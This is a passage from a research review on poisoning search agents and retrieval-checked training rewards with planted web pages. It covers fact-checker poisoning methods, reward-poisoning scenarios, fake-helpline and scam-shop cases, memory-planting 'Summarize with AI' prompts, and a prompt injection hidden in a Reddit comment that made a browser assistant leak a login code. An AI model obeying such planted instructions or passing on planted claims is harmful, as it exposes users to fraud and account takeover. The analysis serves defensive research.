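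More searching does not solve the problem by itself. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it found the primary source in 29.5% of all runs, up from 13.3%, but it still adopted the false answer on 55.5% of the questions it had originally got right. Sometimes it used the extra searches only to look up the planted answer. Asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, Search-R1 read pages naming Tim Hanseroth and searched for "Tim Hanseroth". It learned that he was a songwriter who worked with Carlile and gave his name, although the song's own page named Phil Hanseroth.

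### Training an agent to look past copies

EchoSpec is also the name of the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose. It trains an agent on altered versions of the collection, each with its own target answer:

- Extra paraphrases of the primary source leave the target answer unchanged.
- Copies of a false claim also leave it unchanged.
- Copies of a true claim use the same wording as the false ones, with only the answer swapped, so the agent can't learn to spot falsehood from style or number.
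- An edit to the primary source changes the target to the new, false answer.
- Deleting the primary source makes abstention the target.

The training has two stages. First, a larger model demonstrates searches, using a hint that names the articles leading to the answer. The researchers keep only searches that reach the right result without relying openly on the hint, remove the hint, and train the smaller model to imitate them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the primary source and 0.25 if it has not. Abstaining earns 1 when correct and 0 when unnecessary. A wrong answer receives −λ, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses.

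Suppose the primary source is among the pages retrieved and the agent's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p × (1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With no penalty, as in an ordinary outcome reward, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives the 50% threshold that Pham Van and Tran describe, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Yang and colleagues set the penalty, λ, at 0.1, which gives a threshold of only 9%, or about 29% when the agent has not retrieved the primary source. At the 9% threshold, an agent that maximised its reward would give a traveller a number with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

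Under standard GRPO, the size of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, would have almost no effect. In a group of four responses with two abstentions and two wrong answers, the rewards are 0, 0, −λ and −λ, so the average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive λ. When the researchers trained this way, the agent was soon abstaining on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. They corrected this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation. They also added a bonus for retrieving the primary source and the articles leading to it. The agent gets this bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the threshold for answering stays the same.

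A threshold helps only if the agent's confidence falls when its evidence is bad. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that confidence often does not fall. They gave three open models supporting passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors. The models then gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their measured uncertainty remained low. The experiment changed only the text in the prompt, but it shows a problem for any reward that relies on the agent to judge its own chances of being correct.

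EchoSpec nevertheless produced a large improvement. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B with eight false copies, including results for versions that leave out part of the method.

| Version | False answers adopted | Runs that found the primary source | Correct answers | Abstentions after the source was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
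| Reinforcement learning only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| Full method with no penalty for wrong answers | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 20.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone left the agent more vulnerable than before, even though its training included false pages and gave no credit for repeating them. The agent rarely searched past the copies, so there was little good behaviour to reward. Rewarding truth on attacked questions may therefore not be enough to teach resistance. The penalty mainly affected how often the agent abstained, and made almost no difference to how often it adopted false answers.

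Similar gains appeared in two other models. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 70.0% to 30.6%, and it abstained on 52.5% of questions when the source was deleted, compared with 25.0% when the source was available. The improvement also held with two search methods the agents had not used in training. But the full method still answered few questions correctly, 16.7% under attack and 27.3% without planted pages.

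The agents' resistance also depended partly on the style of their training pages, which an attacker need not imitate. The trained Qwen2.5 7B adopted the false answer 19.0% of the time when one model wrote both the training and test copies, and 38.8% of the time when a different model wrote the test copies. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which the agent missed the primary source. In those runs, it abstained half as often when the wording was unfamiliar.

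EchoSpec offers no protection if the attacker edits the primary source itself. The reward for edited sources counts the false answer as correct, so in those cases it works like a grounding reward. After training, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 7B gave the edited source's false answer rose from 7.9% to 13.5% in one test set and from 10.2% to 16.9% in the other. Its accuracy with unedited sources rose by a similar proportion, so better searching probably explains most of the increase in false answers.

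On the live web, an agent would also have to work out which page is the primary source, information the software already has during training. Larkfield's own contact page is an obvious candidate, but an agent that has found only directories may have no evidence that the page exists. The collection also contained no search-engine manipulation, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### When training makes models override a source

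Other kinds of training can make models less likely to repeat what they read. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which models generally accept in one version and reject in the other. They asked models to summarize each document and measured how much less often the summaries reported the rejected claim accurately. With a direct request, every model showed a gap. The smallest was 3.8 points and the largest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 32.3.

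Preference training widened the gap most. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model whose developers released versions from different stages of training, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points at that stage. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% before preference training to 46.9% after.

The researchers also ran a small test of a grounding reward. They rebuilt the preference pairs to mark faithful summaries of the rejected claims as better, then repeated only the preference training on an 8-billion-parameter model. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is an improvement for summaries. The result also confirms that changing which answers are preferred in training can substantially change how a model treats a document it disagrees with.

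This kind of resistance would do little to help the traveller. When Zahraei and colleagues asked questions about the documents instead of requesting summaries, the average gap across 19 open models was 30.6 points for safety-related claims, 9.5 for ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for contested subjects on which models have no firm belief. A small airline's helpline number resembles the last group, so training a model to reject dangerous health claims would still give it no reason to reject 555-0199.

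Disbelief may have little effect on how faithfully a model restates ordinary facts, even when it has some knowledge of them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to turn each list into sentences. Some lists were true, and others had names, dates or places swapped. False lists lowered the faithfulness score, which ran from 1 to 5, by an average of only 0.049.

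The size of this effect depended on the model doing the scoring. A second judge model scored it at 0.177 but agreed less well with human ratings. The models also had trouble telling true, false and fictional lists apart. The best classified 54% correctly, and the smallest did little better than chance. Occasionally, a model corrected its input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620.

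This experiment prompted models to restate data and involved no training, so it tests how models respond to a prompt. It does not contradict the larger gaps Zahraei and colleagues found. Their documents often made claims that models had strong priors about or that safety training had taught them to avoid, while models had less basis for rejecting the obscure local facts in this experiment.

An instruction to be faithful can also remove useful warnings. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report each document without adding any knowledge or opinion. On safety and social topics, Gemma 3 12B had previously reported the claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which is faithful and also warns the reader. The instruction ruled out such responses, which is largely why the model's faithfulness score on those topics fell by 26.3 points.

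### The controlled experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have trained the same search agent with and without a grounding reward and then attacked both versions with false pages. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison.

| Study | What differs between the versions compared | Does the model search for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Grounding reward, for answers that follow a false passage | No |
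| Si and colleagues | Grounding reward, for answers that follow true or false passages | No |
| Zahraei and colleagues, rebuilt pairs | Grounding reward, for faithful summaries | No |
| Yang and colleagues, audit | Outcome reward | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt or decoding method only | No |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Truth of the text in the prompt only | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text in the prompt only | No |

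The studies that used a grounding reward tested models on supplied texts, while the study that used a searching agent began with an outcome reward. Bi and colleagues come closest to showing that a grounding reward makes a model easier to manipulate, but their model worked from one supplied text, with no publisher to assess and no way to search again.

Testing this argument would require comparing two copies of one model, one rewarded for agreement and the other for truth. For a search agent, both copies could train on the same mixture of pages, one in ten of them false. A third copy, trained only on honest pages, would show whether that training is enough to make a model credulous, as the estimate from CANOE suggests.

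All three copies would need demonstrations of agents that search past a false page. Without them, the copy trained for truth might fail for the same reason as EchoSpec's version without demonstrations, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the choice of reward doesn't matter.

Each training question should appear with both an honest and a false page. Otherwise the agent could learn which questions tend to come with false pages instead of learning to assess the page. Experiments in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* show that this danger is real. When texts that could answer a question came from a different dataset than texts that could not, models seemed to decide whether to answer by recognizing the dataset.

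The test should vary the questions, publishers and attacks to check the argument's predictions. It should also include false pages written by models not used in training, with varying numbers of honest pages alongside them. For each response, the researchers would record whether the agent retrieved the false page, whether it retrieved an honest one, and whether it gave the false answer, gave the true one, mentioned both or abstained. They would also need to measure accuracy on honest pages.

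Detecting small differences would require many questions. Distinguishing a 60% rate of false answers from a 65% rate would take nearly 1,500 questions per version if each version were tested on a separate set, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions for every version would reduce that number. Each version would also need several training runs, because results varied considerably between identical runs in the EchoSpec audit. The amount of computing should be manageable, since a full EchoSpec training run took about two hours on four data-centre chips.

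## Rewards that are themselves checked against web pages

In the experiments described so far, false pages misled a model by appearing in its prompt. Some training methods score the model's answers by checking them against web pages, so a page planted by a fraudster can change the reward even if the model in training never sees it.

### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, designed Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) to reduce false statements in answers that a model writes from memory. Training repeats five steps:

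1. The model writes eight answers to a question, with no documents in its prompt.
2. For each answer, a retriever that matches words picks the eight most relevant passages from a set of web pages saved for that question.
3. A verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with those passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
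5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

Rewards that check for support give no credit to a claim the pages do not mention. Binary RAR does not penalize such a claim, and it also gives "I don't know" a reward of 1.

The method worked well on questions that weren't designed to mislead the model. In Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. Much of the second improvement came from abstaining, which the model did on 55.2% of the questions in one test. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

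The design calls for a store of reliable documents and treats a contradiction with them as an error. To fill the store, the researchers took each question from a real chatbot conversation, entered the chatbot's original response into Google, and saved up to ten of the resulting pages. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages but describe no check on who published the pages. The verifier's instructions label the search results the "factual baseline" and include no guidance for pages that contradict each other.

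A reward can also use the live web. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model with a reward that runs Google searches during training. A checking model splits each answer into claims and counts how many the search results support. The main part of the reward is F ÷ (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Other parts reward detail and relevance. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82 on the main part. If a planted page supported the tenth claim, that score would rise to 0.91.

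Outside text may also influence the scoring criteria. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model writes new criteria during training, based partly on what the agent produced while searching. A false claim the agent picked up from a page could therefore become something later answers must include.

### One group of answers and three sets of pages

Suppose a fraudster who charges travellers to file refund claims publishes pages stating that Larkfield Air refunds cancelled flights only through a paid agent. The airline actually pays refunds directly. During training, the model answers the question "Does a passenger need an agent to get a refund from Larkfield Air?" eight times. Four answers are "no", which is correct, two are "yes", and two are "I don't know". The table shows each answer's reward under Binary RAR and its GRPO advantage.

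| Answer | Verifier sees only honest pages | Verifier sees only planted pages | Verifier sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent needed (true, 4 answers) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Agent needed (false, 2 answers) | 0 (−1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| "I don't know" (2 answers) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |

When the search returns only planted pages, training makes the false answer more likely and the true answer less likely. The last column assumes that the verifier marks down an answer that contradicts even one page. In that case, a fraudster who cannot displace the honest pages can still train the model to stop giving the true answer. The retriever searches with the words of the answer, which may also help the fraudster. An answer that mentions a paid agent is likely to bring up the pages that mention one.

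*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, gives a formula for the damage. If a verifier passes a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, its errors multiply the training signal by

J = 1 − a − b.

J is the share of right answers a verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If the verifier randomly misjudges 10% of each, J is 0.8, and the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. When the verifier is given only planted pages, it passes every wrong answer and rejects every right one. J is then −1, and training pushes the model in the wrong direction as strongly as a perfect verifier would push it in the right one. If this happened on one question in a thousand and the verifier made no other errors, the average J would be 0.998. A developer who monitored only the verifier's overall accuracy would probably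 miss the attack.

Research on noisy rewards is only partly reassuring here. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied verifier errors in training for coding, but its controlled tests drew new random errors each time a question came up. The paper notes that these tests do not model persistent blind spots. A planted page saved in the document store would cause the same error every time.

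The attack is limited because GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. A model answering from memory would almost never produce 555-0199 by chance, so a fraudster could not use Binary RAR to plant that number. The attack suits questions with few possible answers, or claims that the model already makes some of the time. A search agent is more exposed because it could read 555-0199 on the planted page and write it in an answer, and a verifier that retrieved the same page would approve it.

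### Misleading an answer and misleading a reward

A planted page that misleads a model as it answers harms only travellers whose searches return that page. A citation may let them inspect the source, and the harm stops once the page disappears from the search results.

If a web page causes the reward to score a false claim as correct, the claim could become stored in the model's weights. The model might then repeat it to anyone who asked, with no page in the prompt and no source to inspect. The claim would outlast the page and could remain until the developer retrained the model. The model would also be less protected against later pages that repeat the claim, because its own knowledge would not contradict them.

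The second attack is harder to carry out. The fraudster's page has to be on a subject that the training questions cover, and the developer's software has to find it when collecting or searching for evidence. The fraudster may also have to wait until the model is released to find out whether the attack worked.

### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

The verifier in Binary RAR does much the same job as an automated fact-checker, which retrieves evidence and decides whether it supports or refutes a claim. Two studies from 2025 tested how easily planted text can reverse such verdicts.

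*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can add a few short passages to the fact-checker's collection but cannot see or remove what is already there. The attacker first searches the web for evidence against the false verdict. One model then writes a passage designed to overcome that evidence, and another acts as a practice fact-checker. The first model revises the passage, up to 50 times, until the practice checker gives the false verdict. For example, the practice checker rejected several passages defending the claim that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, then accepted one that conceded Amsterdam's constitutional title but called The Hague the de facto capital.

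With five planted passages per claim, the attack reversed 86% of verdicts on average across 11 models when the fact-checker retrieved five passages, and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine. A single planted passage among 5.4 million reversed 58% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts and 44% of GPT-4o's on one set of general-knowledge claims.

Success also depended on what the fact-checker knew. Five passages reversed 52% of GPT-4o's verdicts on claims it judged correctly both with and without evidence, and 98% on claims where it had originally found too little information either way. A claim about a small airline's refund policy probably belongs in the second group.

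Judging each passage separately with GPT-4o and taking a majority vote, a plausible defence, raised the attack's success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. Genuine passages were often inconclusive on their own, while each planted passage contained a complete argument.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks two systems, DEFAME and InFact, that break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The attacker asks the system about a claim, reads its published explanation, and writes false evidence to rebut the points it relies on. Each claim had its own pool of about 823 pieces of evidence collected through Google, so a 1% poisoning rate means about eight planted items. The researchers used only claims that the systems had judged correctly before the attack.

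| Poisoning rate | DEFAME: reversed verdicts | DEFAME: all wrong verdicts | InFact: reversed verdicts | InFact: all wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 54.5% | 74.5% |
| 4% | 58.4% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 77.7% |
| 8% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

The columns for all wrong verdicts also count cases in which the system returned a verdict of insufficient or conflicting evidence. Some of these would produce a wrong reward under Binary RAR, because a false answer would still earn 1 if the verifier found too little evidence to contradict it. The share of wrong rewards for each system would therefore lie between its figures in the two columns.

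The poisoning rates in the two studies are not comparable, because Wu and colleagues planted passages in one large collection and Fact2Fiction used a separate pool for each claim. Binary RAR saved at most ten pages per question, so one planted page would make up at least 10% of them. Getting that page into Google's results would be harder than reaching that percentage.

An attacker would also know less about a verifier inside a company's training system, because that verifier does not publish its explanations. Fact2Fiction also used a verifier's explanations to decide how many planted items to assign to each smaller question. Without that allocation, its success rate against InFact at a 1% poisoning rate fell from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below the 35.8% for the older PoisonedRAG method.

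Both studies measured verdicts on a fixed list of claims, and neither trained a model on the results. Their findings make it plausible that planted pages could produce wrong rewards, but do not show how often a model in training would write the false claim, or whether a few wrong rewards would change its later answers.

### The missing demonstration

No published experiment appears to have planted web pages where a retrieval-checked reward would find them during live training, then tested the trained model. The closest completed training runs were attacked in other ways. For example, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisoned reinforcement learning through the training questions.

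*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that works through the thumbs-up ratings users give to chatbot answers. The attacker told a model to flip a coin and state either that an invented animal called a "wag" exists or that it does not, then approved only the false claim that it exists. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the trained model chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5% before, and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also included the test question. Its general abilities barely changed.

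The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With 2,000 rated answers, it went back to what it had said before training. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 answers were poisoned, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. A fraudster who wants chatbots to volunteer a false refund policy needs them to repeat it in their own words, so the multiple-choice results overstate the danger.

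In a test with false financial news, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. One hundred poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the multiple-choice success rate from 34% before training to 73%. Binary RAR showed each question to the model at most four times, for a maximum of 32 scored answers. The two training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a fraudster would probably need to affect several training questions about the same claim. A web publisher also cannot guarantee a supply of false answers to approve, as the coin-flip prompts did.

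EchoSpec avoids this weakness. Yang and colleagues fixed the target answers in advance, so the false copies in its training collections could not change which answers counted as correct.

### Safer document stores and what they cost

A developer can check answers against a frozen store, a copy of web pages made on a fixed date. Nobody can add to it during training, and every run uses the same evidence. But freezing the store does not make its contents reliable. If the copy includes a planted page, that page stays in the store even after it is gone from the web. Binary RAR used a frozen store, as did *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trained search agents on about 32 million pages from more than a million web domains, far too many for people to vet.

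Curated stores, which contain only sources that somebody has chosen, keep out most of what a fraudster could publish, but they also leave out much that is true. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia on which researchers often train search agents lacked the necessary evidence for 3,321 of 9,000 training questions, or 37%. Adding the missing documents improved the agents more than the choice of training algorithm did. Under Binary RAR, gaps also let false answers pass, because an answer passes when no page contradicts it.

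An old store of pages can also penalise true answers. If a reward checks answers against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a model would score 0 for naming Charles III as the British head of state and 1 for naming Elizabeth II.

Studies disagree about how much search agents lose by training offline. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two agents that differed only in where they searched, each for one pass through the data. The one that searched a local copy of Wikipedia was 1.88 percentage points less accurate than the one that used live Google results, but it trained 13 times faster. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on the live web consistently did better, though it compared agents that also differed in other ways. Both results concern the pages an agent searches, so an agent could still practise on the live web while the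 verifier checked its answers against separate, curated pages.

A dated store records when each page first appeared, so a developer can exclude pages newer than, for example, six months. This would exclude a directory that a fraudster published last week, but it would also exclude Larkfield's announcement of a new refund policy, and a fraudster could get around it by waiting. For facts that change often, such as refund policies, the developer could leave the questions out of this kind of training and have the model look up the answers when users ask.

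## Cases recorded outside the laboratory

Since 2025, journalists, security companies and academics have documented various cases in which public chatbots repeated false claims from the web or obeyed hidden instructions. Investigators of these cases usually have to work backwards from a false answer, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the planted page and can check whether the model read it.

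### False helplines

The Larkfield fraud closely resembles Dark Sourcery, a real campaign that the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described in September 2026. According to Globes, their detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts with false support numbers appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. Scammers put emojis and special characters into the numbers, which helps the numbers get past filters but still lets chatbots read them. They also plant PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026).

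ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI answers at the top of its search results) have given users some of these phone numbers. A caller reaches a professional-sounding call centre that offers to change a ticket, then charges far more than the airline would or asks for card details. The harm is real, but nobody has published a count of the victims. The figure of 374 is the number of brands that scammers targeted, and a chatbot may have given out false phone numbers for only some of them.

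Removing the posts does little good because chatbots can still read archived copies online. Most of the companies the researchers contacted replied that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix. Google said misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because a model's answers vary from one query to the next, so the results were not reproducible.

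Variation in a chatbot's answers is a weak reason to dismiss a report. Suppose a chatbot gives travellers a false number in 10% of its answers. An engineer who repeats the question once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the false number. A fair check would repeat the question many times and report how often the false number appears.

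Other security companies have found the same technique. Aurascape described planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity and AI Overviews, in a report covered by Gizmodo. ZeroFox found fake contact details on legitimate websites, including one belonging to Washington University in St. Louis. Scammers had also posted lists of links on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, probably to help search engines find the linked pages sooner.

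ZeroFox believes that the choice of website matters because Gemini and Copilot give more weight to .gov and .edu addresses. Outsiders cannot check how those products score their sources. If ZeroFox is right, a scammer who can upload a file to a university's website benefits from the university's reputation, even though nobody there wrote the file.

### Scam shops

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

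These percentages overstate how often a shopper would reach a working scam. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even mentions with a warning. Podqi also counted abandoned web addresses, which a scammer could buy later, and sellers of suspected counterfeits. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, so about 5% of the answers recommended one.

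ChatGPT mentioned risky sites more often than Gemini but was much better at warning about them. It gave a warning in 24% of the answers that mentioned one. If each assistant supplied a third of the answers, Gemini and Perplexity together gave a warning in about 3% of theirs.

The test also combines two errors that a grounding reward would treat differently. Some assistants invented regional shops for brands that have none, which the reward would discourage. Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its products. If the website claimed to be the official shop, that answer would earn the reward. The 15% figure doesn't separate the two errors, so it can't show whether Perplexity needs more grounding or more skepticism about its sources.

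Answers about well-known brands contained risky links about half as often as answers about small ones, and 16% of answers about international delivery or regional websites contained them. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so any single figure may soon be out of date. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their accuracy and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not follow real shoppers, so it has no evidence about losses.

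An earlier case comes closer to showing harm. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, stopped trading independently, and scammers built convincing copies of its website. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to fake stores, which exposed some users to fraud. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that the copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing.

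Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, discovered the links. Its representative Anna Jones suggested that criminals might have "poisoned" the data ChatGPT uses. That remains a suspicion, because a copied shop also deceives people who use an ordinary search engine, so its owners may not have had chatbots in mind. The retailer's disappearance may have been enough to produce the links, since little remains online to contradict the copies once a company's own website is gone or out of date.

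### Pages planted as a test

Two investigators planted the false pages themselves, which makes the route from page to answer much clearer. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes on an article for his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to people who asked, though Claude did not.

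The claim must have come through search, because training could not have added it within a day. Germain also noticed that the chatbots sometimes said the article might be a joke. After he added "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously. He did not measure this, but it suggests that the models detected a reason for doubt and then relied on the page's own assurance. Gemini did not tell users where the ranking came from, so they could not judge the source.

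Nobody else had written about the subject, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for it was a flat line. The test therefore shows that one page can control the answer to a question nobody else has covered, but it provides little evidence about popular questions. Claude's resistance is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have read the article and doubted it, or may never have retrieved it. Google replied that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam, but an average over all searches can hide a complete failure on obscure ones.

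The search-marketing company Ahrefs tested AI assistants with an invented brand in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. The brand had an official list of frequently asked questions, and a made-up "investigation" on Medium, an open blogging site, contradicted it. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode relied on the Medium article over the official page and repeated the article's false details, such as the founder's name. Another assistant made nothing up but never used the official page.

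The lack of any contradicting page therefore cannot explain every case. The official page was still weak counterevidence, because no independent source had ever mentioned the brand. It is also often sensible to trust an outside investigation over a company's account of itself, but a model has no easy way to tell a real investigation from an invented one.

### Instructions in buttons and comments

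Some companies have tried to influence assistants with instructions instead of false facts. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts, from 31 companies, that also told the assistant to remember the company, for example as "a trusted source for citations". Assistants that keep notes between conversations could then favour the company weeks later, when answering a different question.

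All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its promoters advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Several prompts promoted websites about health or finance, where biased advice could do serious damage.

However, Microsoft recorded attempts and published no success rates. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. Its account of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on a biased recommendation is hypothetical.

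Unlike indirect prompt injection, this technique delivers the instruction as the user's own message. Microsoft's defences include separating what the user asks from what a web page contains, but that would not stop a prompt the user appears to have written. Filters for known phrases, and settings that let users inspect and delete an assistant's memories, are more relevant. A grounding reward offers no protection, because it does not penalise an assistant for favouring one company's pages.

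In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), the browser company Brave demonstrated an indirect prompt injection against Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in assistant that can act on the user's behalf. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant carried out the instructions. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code for that account, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both in a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used the address and code to take over the account.

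Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete. A test in mid-August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, but after publishing its findings Brave discovered that the fix still did not fully work. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the same kind of weakness in Bing Chat two years earlier. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they prove that the products were vulnerable but not that criminals had exploited them.

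Perplexity treated Brave's report as a flaw to fix, while Google and OpenAI rejected the reports about false helplines. This may be because developers can forbid an assistant to obey a Reddit comment, but cannot forbid it to pass on phone numbers from web pages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin stories in enormous numbers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time when tested by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network deliberately targets the material chatbots retrieve. They also write that its 3.6 million articles from 2024 are now part of what Western AI systems produce, a claim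 that goes well beyond what an audit of answers can establish.

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, also argued in February 2025 that the Pravda network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic that became known as "LLM grooming" (Meduza, 2025). DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's websites, and that answers by ChatGPT and Gemini included material from them without mentioning the network's links to Russia.

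*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, offers a different explanation. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda website. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

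| Questions | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda website |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The study attributes this pattern to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns poor ones. On this view, a chatbot cites Pravda because nobody else has written about, for example, a laboratory in Armenia. The remedy would be better journalism on neglected subjects, along with warnings when a search finds few good sources. The researchers also worry that exaggerating the network's power helps the Kremlin, because its propagandists can use such claims to justify their budgets.

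The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions meant to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own results suggest that NewsGuard's figure of 33% is too high. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%. The comparison is imperfect because they tested four chatbots instead of ten, several weeks later, when the products may have changed.

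The study's case against grooming is strongest when applied to training. If the network's articles had changed what the models learned, the network's claims should also have turned up in answers about well-known subjects. The case is much weaker against deliberate manipulation through search. Planted pages compete with reliable ones for a place in the results, so they should appear mainly on neglected topics whether or not anyone aimed them at chatbots.

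A data void can therefore be the reason an attack works. The Larkfield fraudster depends on one, and a propagandist would benefit from finding one too. The researchers accept that people may create data voids on purpose, for instance by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover.

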